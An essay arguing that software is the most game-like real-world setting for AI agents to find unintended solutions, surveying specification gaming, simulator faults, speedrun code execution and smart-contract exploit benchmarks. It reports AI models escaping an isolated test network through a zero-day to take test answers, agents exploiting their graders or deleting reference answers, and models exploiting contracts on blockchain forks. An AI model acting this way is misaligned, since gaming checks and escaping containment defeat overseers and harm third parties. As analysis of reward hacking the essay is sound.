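# Software and digital infrastructure as the most game-like part of the real world

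## The argument and its premises

AI systems that learn by trial and error often reach their goals in ways their designers did not foresee. Researchers have recorded dozens of such cases, many of them in video games and simulations, but disagree about how far these cases apply elsewhere. One view is that it depends on where the AI acts, because software and computer networks resemble games in the respects that produced the surprises, while machines, laboratories and human institutions resemble games much less.

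Two cases show the likeness between games and real-world software. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a program to play Qbert, an arcade game in which the player hops between platforms. After finishing the first level, the program jumped about in no obvious pattern and triggered a bug. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The researchers could not explain why the jumping triggered the bug. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability when the models escaped their isolated network through a flaw unknown even to the software's maker. They then took answers to the test from the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) attributed the episode to the pursuit of "a rather narrow testing goal". The models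 were meant to attack software in the test, but not this software.

### Basic terms

Both systems are agents, meaning AI systems that take a sequence of actions towards a goal and see the results. An agent's environment is everything it acts on and observes, which is an arcade game in one case and a set of connected computers in the other. The usual way to train an agent by trial and error is reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes it as repeated experiment in pursuit of a number, the reward. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that preceded a high reward become more likely.

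Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an older, simpler method related to this one. In each round, their procedure made 798 randomly altered copies of the current player, let each copy play one game, and blended the 50 best into the next player. Because the procedure selects copies by score and ignores what the makers of Qbert intended, it treats exploiting a bug the same as playing skillfully if both raise the score equally.

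An unintended solution reaches the stated goal in a way the designers did not foresee or want. When it also defeats the purpose of the task, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases by where the weakness lies. In some, the reward is flawed, as when a racing game gives points for something other than finishing the race. In others, the reward is sound but the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, but the Qbert bug belongs to the second group. It was a simulator fault, meaning an error in the program running a game or simulation that lets an agent do something the modelled world would not allow.

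The vocabulary for ordinary software comes from computer security. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives plain definitions in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). Bugs are mistakes in software, and a modern application generally has hundreds of them, if not thousands. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose to gain something. An exploit is the input or sequence of actions that triggers it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. The OpenAI models got out through a zero-day. The Qbert agent's jumping was also an exploit, and the bug behind it would have counted as a vulnerability if anyone had stood to lose by it.

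### The argument

In numbered form the argument is this:

1. Early general AI, meaning the first systems that can do many kinds of work rather than one, acts mostly through software.
2. Software has exact states, fast retries, automatic checks of success and many undiscovered flaws.
3. These features, and nothing peculiar to games, explain why game agents find unintended solutions.

Evidence from games is therefore more directly relevant to what AI will do in software than to what it will do in physical or social settings.

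A computer can record an exact state in full and restore it. The same actions from that state then give the same result, unless the program uses randomness or outside input. A reset returns the environment to an earlier state so that another attempt can start from there. A verifier automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded, so a human does not have to judge it. The fourth feature, undiscovered flaws, gives these attempts something to find.

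A simple calculation shows how these premises combine. Suppose that each attempt has a small probability *p* of finding an exploitable flaw, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one hit in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1%, and three million give about 95%. Easy resets raise *n*, and a large stock of flaws raises *p*. The agent also needs a verifier to notice a hit, and exact states, without which the hit might never work again. Real agents learn from partial successes, so the formula is only a rough guide and can greatly overstate how long the search takes. Repeatability is limited even in games. The same trained Qbert agent scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs with slightly different starting conditions.

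As stated, the argument is missing a premise. Its conclusion compares software with physical and social settings, so it also needs the claim that those settings have the four features to a lesser degree. The premise about where early general AI acts explains why the conclusion matters but does not help establish it, since games could be good evidence about software even if AI acted only in factories.

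### An analogy resting on shared causes

The inference is an analogy, and analogies vary greatly in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it grants that the two are hard to separate completely. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. The argument about software is meant to justify a prediction, so a general likeness between games and computers is not enough. In the 1960s Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science whose account Pietsch reviews, proposed a stricter requirement. The features the two cases share must be causally connected with the thing predicted, and no known difference between the cases may undermine that connection. In medicine, likewise, a drug trial in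 rats bears on human patients to the extent that the drug works through a mechanism that rats and humans share.

In one respect, the step from games to software is shorter than the step from rats to people, because a video game is itself a program. When an agent exploits faults in a game's code, the inference is from some programs to other programs. The fault in Qbert, for example, was an ordinary software bug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, noted that an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario. Its first example of reward hacking was an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, in the code that computes its reward.

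The argument is weaker for cases where the agent merely collected points in a way the designers disliked. The problem in those cases was the choice of what to reward, and people choose bad targets for factories and schools too. Such cases may apply about equally to every setting, in which case they would not support a conclusion about software in particular.

### What would defeat each premise

The argument depends on the premise that early general AI acts mostly through software, in the sense that the things it changes in order to succeed are themselves files, accounts, programs and machines on a network. It isn't enough that the AI's output comes from a computer, since that is true of every AI. By that standard, an AI that persuades a manager by email or steers a robot arm would also be acting in software, although neither the manager nor the arm comes with resets and exact states. If early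 general AI worked mainly by advising people or driving robots, the premise would be false in the sense the argument requires.

Doubts about the four features centre on live systems, meaning software in use, with real data, users and defenders. Someone with a private copy of a program can reset it at will, but nobody can reset a bank that has noticed a failed attempt and locked the account. Other users also change a live system's state between tries. Success may depend on something no program can check, such as whether a report's conclusions are right. If most software that matters were like this most of the time, the premise would hold only for copies in a laboratory. A steep fall in the number of undiscovered flaws would weaken the premise in a different way, because the search would still be fast but would find nothing.

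The causal premise is the hardest to establish because there are competing explanations. Perhaps game agents exploited bugs because they were narrow systems with no common sense, and a system that understood the point of a game would play it properly. Dharna and colleagues reject this explanation. Models trained on a vast range of human writing still exploit flaws in their tasks, and they have more knowledge to do it with. One of their examples is FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems. It worked out where the reference answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered that memory to make the answer easier to reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares a well-known boat-racing agent from a decade earlier with the company's current models, and describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software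 package. The agent used an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface to obtain the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

These cases suggest that neither narrowness nor anything peculiar to games is the whole explanation, but they do not show that the four features caused the unintended solutions. Evidence for that would come from settings where a feature is missing and unintended solutions are rarer. Physical settings are the natural place to look, though Dharna and colleagues include one physical case that complicates the comparison. A circuit evolved on real hardware was supposed to generate a signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

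They also describe a difference between games and software that would make the inference from games an underestimate. A search over game moves can change only what happens in the game, but candidate programs run on the computer that evaluates them, so they can sometimes interfere with their own evaluation.

### Early statements

In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) responded to the old objection that games are a special case. They had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. Some came from simulator bugs, such as a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. They conceded that a reader might find these examples amusing but irrelevant, because the real world has no simulator bugs. But they argued that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction",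 in which the designers assume something false about the environment and the agent finds a solution that depends on the mistake.

Krakovna and colleagues gave a system for optimising road traffic as a real-world counterpart. Its designers might assume, probably without ever thinking about it, that the infrastructure that routes the traffic has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover otherwise. They expected this kind of error to become more common as tasks grew too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They also pointed out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designers wanted.

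This is a sound answer to the objection but a very general one, because designers also hold false assumptions about pumps and people. The essay's example is narrower than the principle. Its real-world counterpart to a simulator bug is a hypothetical flaw in software, where the correspondence is closest. The essay does not compare software with other settings.

Schneier made a similar argument a year later from the perspective of computer security, and was more explicit about the conditions. In his Belfer Center essay, he argues that before an AI can start on a solution, someone must put all the rules of the environment into a form a computer can use, set a goal, and provide feedback on how well the AI is doing. The game of Go easily meets these conditions, which is why, in his view, most examples of reward hacking at the time came from simulated environments. His conditions overlap with the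 features in the numbered argument. Formal rules correspond to exact states, and a goal with feedback amounts to a verifier. He also expected flaws in any large body of interacting rules, including the tax code.

Schneier expected AI to target other systems besides software. He named financial systems as probably the first place to look for hacks devised by AI, because people design financial rules to be "algorithmically tractable". Ambiguity would make hacks harder for an AI to find elsewhere. Parts of tax law are too vague to translate into code, and to invent something like the curved hockey stick, an AI would have to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of the puck. He called ambiguity a "near-term security defense" and expected it to weaken once AI could understand the world broadly.

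He also confined the essay to specialised AI because he thought practical uses of general AI were "probably decades away". That forecast now looks wrong. Five years later, he wrote in the Schneier on Security post *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that generative models from several companies were getting really good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An earlier post on the same blog, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, had already described agents that hack computers on their own and improve "faster than most of us expected".

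The error calls into question Schneier's conditions as well as his dates. A specialised system needs a person to formalise the rules for it, but a general model can read the manual, source code or statute itself, so ambiguity may offer less protection than he thought in 2021. By 2026 he expected the same models to be as effective at finding tax loopholes as at finding software flaws.

The conclusion needs a comparison with physical machines, and the clearest version is in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Nathan Lambert. Robots often learn in a simulator before they are tried on real hardware. Engineers call the difference between a simulation and the physical thing it models the reality gap. Lambert is thankful for this gap because it prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour. A trick that depends on a simulator fault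 fails on a real robot. Mechanical systems also respond orders of magnitude more slowly than electronics, which limits how fast an agent can learn from them. He finds neither protection in the digital world, where "the sim is real" and feedback takes no longer than a server's delay. Lambert does not test this reasoning, but it is closer to the numbered argument than either of the better-known essays.

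### Ability, inclination and harm

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that agents can find unintended solutions, that they will look for them unasked, and that the results could be catastrophic. The numbered argument supports only the first. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect well-trained general agents not to exploit the flaws.

Games are poor evidence about what agents do unasked, because an agent like the one that played Qbert has a score but no instructions to overstep. A general model receives its task in words and can often work out what the person wanted. Schneier distinguished an AI that somebody instructs to hack a system from one that does so inadvertently, and he thought inadvertent hacking more dangerous because people might never know it had happened. The July 2026 incident fits neither description well, because OpenAI had prompted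 its models to look for exploits and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work, but had not told them to take answers from another company. The agent that copied the software package is a clearer example of unasked behavior. It was assigned to recreate a program, and OpenAI reports that it questioned whether the copying was allowed before going ahead.

Whether the results could be catastrophic depends mostly on what the software controls and whether anyone can undo the damage. A million unearned points in Qbert harmed nobody, but a similar flaw in the traffic system that Krakovna and colleagues imagined could endanger drivers, and finding it would take no more skill. Serious harm does not even require skill at finding flaws, since a mediocre agent with the administrator's password to a hospital network can do far more damage than a brilliant one confined to a sealed copy of a program.

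## What agents found in games

Agents found unintended solutions in simulations long before anyone tested a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from more than 50 researchers about digital evolution, the family of search methods that also produced the Qbert player. The best-known story dates from 1994.

The cases fall into three kinds. In the first, the designers stated the goal badly, so the score rewarded something they did not want. In the second, the agent exploited a fault in the simulator. In the third, the agent achieved the designers' real goal, within the rules as they understood them, in a way they had not thought of. Lehman and colleagues sort their stories in nearly the same way, but add a fourth group for results that resemble biology.

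### Badly stated goals

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve to walk or to move like snakes. Instead, they evolved tall, stiff bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some added a somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

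Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became towers and scored well by standing still. He changed the score to measure how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures then scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers, so he watched them. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked off and toppled head first, which swung its foot high into the air.

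The most cited case is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned the game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. The company had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each pass to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, so anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have thought it raced very well.

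### Simulator faults

In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design control software for the cables that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software had to vary the pressure on two drums so that the plane stopped quickly without hurting the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he looked for a bug in the search program, found none, and turned to the physics simulator. The winning designs applied a force too large for the memory set aside to store it, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the pilot and gave the designs a perfect score, although the landings would have been exceptionally violent.

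In a student competition at the University of Texas in the same year, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board without edges. One of them, an evolved neural network, began winning many games by placing its first mark extremely far away. Its opponents' programs expanded their stored board to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The fault was in the opponents' programs, and the evolved network had no information about their code.

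An agent also exploited a bug in Qbert, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed when they inspected the play of their trained agents. The agent scored close to a million points, while the earlier record for an AI player was around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Lehman and colleagues add that the original developers of Qbert, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

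Repairing one fault sometimes exposed another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

### Surprising strategies that broke no rule

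Other surprises pleased the designers. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The search found a gait even for the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, where the team had assumed it would find none. The robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

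The richest example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of agents played in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The teams trained by playing each other, so whenever one improved, the other faced a new problem.

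After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking the boxes in place. Some 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the shelters. Ten million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding it across the arena to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box first. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted the chasing, the hiding and the shelters, but not the riding on boxes.

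Other tricks from the same experiment fit the other two kinds. Packt Hub lists several that OpenAI reported. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, a hider would occasionally take a box and run away with it forever, which satisfied the scoring rule but spoiled the game. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to get rid of the ramps, and some seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

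### Where the lines blur

Box surfing is hard to classify. The seekers did their task, which was to see the hiders, without breaking any stated rule, and the program ran exactly as written. Seen this way, the move is clever play, and Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of strategy.

The move works, however, because the simulation lets agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are not standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore grip the box and push both of them along. A person who tried this on a real crate would go nowhere. Later in the paper, Baker and colleagues list box surfing among the ways agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and call these behaviours unwanted. The strategy is therefore legitimate under the simulation's rules but a fault when judged against the world the simulation is meant to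 model.

Two papers, both co-written by Chrabaszcz and Hutter, disagree about whether a second trick in Qbert exploited a bug. The agent repeatedly jumped off the platform next to an enemy, which followed it and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain another, which would be within the rules. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the agent's death, which they call a known bug.

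Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum and doubt that it can be cleanly divided. Their example at one end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move startled experts and proved pivotal. Their example at the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It turned the red block over instead, because the reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. They write that they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart. The designers' intention settles most cases, but designers seldom write down everything they intend.

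### What each kind needs

Distinguishing the three kinds is still useful because they depend on different conditions. A badly stated goal can cause failures wherever a measure differs from what people want and there is pressure to raise it. Lehman and colleagues compare their cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, and Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. The same kind of failure as in the boat race could happen in a sales department, so the boat race is weak evidence about software in particular.

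Agents can find surprising strategies only in an environment with enough parts to combine. Baker and colleagues saw fewer stages of strategy appear when they made the layout of the arena less varied, and they doubted that their version of the game allowed more than six. Large software systems have enough parts to combine, but so do workshops and markets.

Simulator faults occur only in faulty programs. A warehouse robot, for example, cannot reach a shelf by overflowing the number that represents gravity. Therefore, only simulator faults, of the three kinds, support a claim about software in particular, and the argument from games depends mainly on them.

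### The game as a piece of software

A game or simulator is a program, so it has the same types of faults as other software. Feldt's planes relied on a number overflow, a standard programming error. The tic-tac-toe network made other people's programs run out of memory, which a security engineer would call a denial-of-service attack if it happened over a computer network. Feldt's experiment also led to proposals to use evolution to find bugs on purpose, which Lehman and colleagues describe as early work in search-based software engineering.

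The collection also includes cases with no game or simulated world. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and counting how many tests each version passes. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

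Human players have exploited game faults much further than these agents did. Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible, and some of them build their runs with software tools. *Pokémon Plays Twitch* (Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter) describes the method. The player runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and can slow the game down, step through it one frame at a time, and save or restore the state of the entire machine. The player loses only a moment on a failed attempt, because they can go back to the last saved state and try something else. The finished run is a list of the buttons to press in each frame.

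The most famous results are in Super Mario World, a Nintendo game from 1990. *Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) presents a run that reaches the closing credits in under 100 seconds, most of them spent arranging objects in the game's memory. The run's record lists 45,875 returns to a saved state. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) explains a shorter, 42-second run that is easier to follow.

Mario rides a dinosaur, Yoshi, that eats things with its tongue. When Yoshi eats a power-up such as a mushroom, the game gives Mario its effect. One type of enemy, the chuck, is mistakenly marked as a power-up. This normally does no harm, because Yoshi's tongue passes through chucks. Masterjun had Mario touch a coin just as Yoshi's tongue caught it. The coin disappeared, but the game still treated the tongue as holding whatever occupied the coin's slot in memory. A chuck then appeared in that slot,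 and Yoshi ate it.

The game now looked up the routine for this power-up. The developers had never written one, so the lookup produced a wrong address, and the processor jumped there. Nothing was connected at that address, so the processor ran leftover values as instructions until it reached the place where the console stores controller signals. The processor cannot distinguish numbers that represent buttons from numbers that represent commands, so it ran the controller signals too. Masterjun had chosen the final five frames of button presses so that, as commands, they switched the game to its ending.

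Security researchers would recognise each step. Unusual input causes the program to treat data as instructions, and the player can then run their own code. Besides ending the game, this code can do other things. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) used a similar flaw to take over the machine, and the team showed it live on a real console at a charity event. Cecil and colleagues recount that they programmed Snake and Pong into Super Mario World through the controller ports. A year later they started from a Pokémon cartridge, broke out into the console's working memory, and made the console display a live internet chat.

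People have done some of this by hand. Hackaday (2015) reported that a player known as SethBling, using an ordinary console, moved objects in a game to exact positions so that the table of their coordinates formed instructions, which he then made the console execute. The next year, according to Fortune (2016), he used glitches to write 331 bytes of instructions into memory, enough for the game Flappy Bird. Getting the original Super Mario Bros. to run players' own code took longer. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* describes how speedrunners eventually did it, though only in the version for a Japanese disk system.

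No AI took part in the classic runs. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) stress in *We Call This Controller Skip* that people make tool-assisted runs manually, without AI search. The runs show how much a game program can contain and how far someone with saved states and patience can get, but not what agents do. Thacker (2026) gives more recent evidence about agents in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*. He wanted to break the old dungeon game NetHack in the style of an expert player who showed off new bugs at an annual tournament, so he gave the task to the model GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue. Within a few hours, it found a crash that a player could cause at any time, due to an error in how the program stores the width of the terminal window.

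### How far to trust the lists

Dozens of such stories do not show that agents usually behave this way. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues list about 60 examples but did not count the agents that played as intended, so their list would look the same whether the examples came from 600 experiments or six million.

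In their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight games, three times each with their own method and three times each with a rival method proposed by OpenAI. Only one of those 48 agents used the blinking platforms to score anywhere near a million. Many of the others settled into mediocre play. In the submarine game Seaquest, most agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and died when the oxygen ran out.

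A newer test suggests the same about language models. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues asked agents built on models from the summer of 2026 to finish ten games as quickly as they could. In one setting, the agents could edit a complete list of button presses, replay it and try again. Most improved only slightly on the run they started from. On one level of the platform game SuperTux, agents that began with a slow run of 9,498 frames never got below 8,412, while those that managed to build a route from nothing finished in 1,844 to 2,405. Starting from a working run seems to have kept agents near the obvious route. The test rewards speed by any means, so it is only an indirect measure of how well agents find faults.

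The lists probably also leave a lot out. Researchers tend to treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on, and Lehman and colleagues say that most such results never reached print. OpenAI says in its post on hide-and-seek that agents exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways "quite often", but gives no figures. Research set-ups can also block exploits. Cook and colleagues point out that agents in a well-known Mario competition make decisions 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so the agents cannot perform tricks that depend on a single frame. Cook and colleagues also know of no game-playing agent with access to a game's settings menu, which human speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 open several times in a run. The true rate of exploits could be higher or lower than the stories suggest.

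Selection bias is a bigger problem for comparisons. Most of the contributors worked with simulations, so their stories are bound to include many simulator faults. This may only reflect who replied to the mailing list, so it does not show that physical machines and institutions have fewer faults to exploit. That comparison needs separate evidence.

The agents in the older cases also didn't know what their designers intended so, unlike an agent that understood the task, they could not have decided to cheat. In 2016 OpenAI suggested that agents might gain the common sense they lacked from human demonstrations, a little human feedback, or practice on many similar games.

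The stories do show that a search can find a usable flaw in a program without understanding the program. One confirmed case is enough to prove this, so for this purpose it hardly matters how the stories were selected. The confirmed cases involve evolution and reinforcement learning, and they come from home-made simulators as well as commercial games. In several of them, the people responsible for the program learned of the flaw only from the agent's behaviour, and a suspiciously good score was often the only warning.

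## Exact states and exact copies

Feldt's landing controllers exploited an error in a model of an aircraft and would have failed on a real one. Because the speedrunners' button presses exploited errors in Super Mario World itself, they also worked on a real console.

### Discrete, deterministic and fully observable

AI courses classify environments by several properties, three of which determine whether an exact copy is possible and useful. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore call an environment discrete if it has a limited number of distinct observations and actions. Exact copying also requires discrete states, so that a finite string of symbols can record each state completely. Notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County call an environment deterministic if the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. An environment is fully observable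 if the agent's sensors detect everything about the state that matters for choosing an action.

Chess is discrete, fully observable, and strictly deterministic except for the opponent's free choice. Poker is also discrete, but players can't see each other's cards. Poker also shows how randomness differs from hidden information. The shuffle is random, but it fixes the order of the deck, so the next card is already determined even though the players don't know what it is.

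A file system, the part of a computer that organises data into files and folders, is discrete because it consists of bits. It is deterministic because deleting a file from a given state has the same result every time. It is observable to an administrator, who can list everything, but only partly to an ordinary user, who cannot open other people's files. A walking robot has none of these properties. Its joint angles vary continuously, its feet slip by a different amount at each step, and no sensor measures the exact friction of the floor.

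Discreteness makes an exact copy possible, because two strings of bits can match completely, while any measurement of a joint angle has some error. Determinism means that actions rehearsed on the copy will have the same effect on the original. Without observability, an agent may not know whether it is working with the right copy.

### A simulated robot is only a model

A robot simulator is a program and usually deterministic, while a real robot is neither. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how much the reality gap between the two distorts results. They 3D-scanned a room, built a replica of it in the Habitat simulator, and had nine programs navigate between the same points in both. Each program ran five routes through each of three obstacle layouts, three times per route, for a total of 405 runs in the simulator and 405 with a real wheeled robot. The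 real runs took 40.5 hours.

In the simulator, all but one of the programs succeeded almost every time. On the robot, their success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. The main cause was that Habitat, like many video games, lets an agent that walks into a wall slide along it instead of stopping. The programs had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts, in effect passing through obstacles. This failed on the real robot, which stops when its bumper touches something. When Kadian and colleagues switched off sliding in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

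They also tried adding random errors to the simulated movements, since no real robot moves exactly as commanded. The best match came with no added errors, which they took as a sign that their error model was inaccurate.

Some newer simulators predict real performance well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real performance for picking up objects, with less certainty for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling of objects but 0.74 over all its tasks. These figures do not show that simulator tricks now work on robots, because the program tested in *X2Real* had learned only from real data and so could not have learned the simulator's faults. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns against trusting a simulator because it looks realistic, and recommends paired tests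 of the kind Kadian and colleagues ran.

### A copy of a program is the program

Let *f* be the rule that turns a state *s* and an action *a* into the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*). A simulator replaces *f* with an approximation, *g*. An agent trained on *g* is rewarded for any action where *g* gives a better result than *f* would, so training pushes it towards the simulator's errors. A copied program has the same *f* as the original, including any bugs. If it also starts from the same *s* and receives the same inputs, the same sequence of actions must end in the same state.

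Because software can be copied exactly, an exploit that an agent finds on a private copy works on every installation with the same version and settings, provided that nothing else affects the result. One search can therefore give access to thousands of machines.

Engineers already rely on exact copies of software. *EvoCLINICAL* (2023), a paper about a cancer registry's software, repeats an argument from Facebook that a software system and its working replica can be "true twins". In theory, engineers can make any change to either one, which they can't do with a physical machine. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes how the owner of a cloud system can snapshot its components after an attack and run the copies in a private cloud, where an AI agent tests repairs.

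To plan, the agent also has to estimate a simplified map of how an attack could spread. If the map is wrong, a plan that looks good on it can fail on the replica, just as a gait that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. The reality gap therefore remains in software unless the agent works on a copy of the system rather than a model of it.

### Public blockchains

The purest example is a public blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the record includes smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and transfer it automatically. People use a contract by sending it a transaction, and the network collects transactions into numbered blocks. A transaction takes effect either completely or not at all. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can restore the state at a given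 block and replay exactly what followed.

Programmers call a private continuation of a blockchain a fork. An attacker can use one to rehearse a theft on copies of the real contracts and balances before sending anything to the network, so a failed rehearsal costs no money and alerts nobody.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a project with Anthropic that tested AI agents this way. They used 405 contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent received the source code and a fork of the blockchain at a chosen block, and had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it. An attempt succeeded if the program raised the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

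The models might have read about the older attacks during training, so the team looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. The models exploited 19 of these, or 55.8%, worth up to $4.6 million. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 13 of 20. The counts are a better measure of skill than the dollar total, since two of the 19 flaws made up 92% of the money.

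Xiao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on forks containing 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two zero-days, worth a total of $3,694. In one, a function that was only supposed to estimate a user's rewards also increased them. In the other, the contract did not check who was entitled to its fees. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the profit would have been small.

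The researchers never touched a live blockchain, but both flaws had consequences on one. Four days after the agents found the unprotected fees, a real attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The team was arranging to rescue the money exposed by the rewards function when an anonymous stranger recovered it and returned it to its owners. The flaw found on the fork was real, but the balances had changed by the time anyone acted. A fork matches the blockchain exactly only at the block where it begins, and other people's transactions can arrive before the one an attacker has rehearsed.

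Newer models do better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 attacks reported since the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 cases, taking $35 million in simulated money. Huang and colleagues built a larger test from 541 past attacks and used 200 of them to test exploitation. The best agent, built on GPT-5.5, scored 43.7%, although it was given the location and type of each flaw. Full marks required matching the original attacker's profit. The two results are hard to compare because the models, cases and scoring differ.

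OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws from code audits, up from 33.3% for GPT-5. The test used a clean local blockchain, with stand-ins for some contracts, instead of a fork of the live one. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the data and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

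Finding a working attack can still be hard with an exact copy. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases in which an attacker had distorted a price that a contract calculated from the blockchain's state. The agent seemed to solve 10, but it had looked up later transactions, including the real attacks. When they cut off that access, it solved two. With written guidance drawn from the same 20 incidents, it solved 14. It identified the flaw every time, but failed when it missed a step in a long plan or wrongly concluded that the plan would not be profitable.

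Live thefts are harder to interpret. Business Standard's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* describes two attacks in April 2026 that took almost $600 million. Investigators at TRM Labs think the attackers used AI to choose targets and design the exploits, but they infer this from how sophisticated the attacks were.

### Where software fits badly

Most software is less open than a blockchain, and the ways in which it falls short weaken the comparison by very different amounts.

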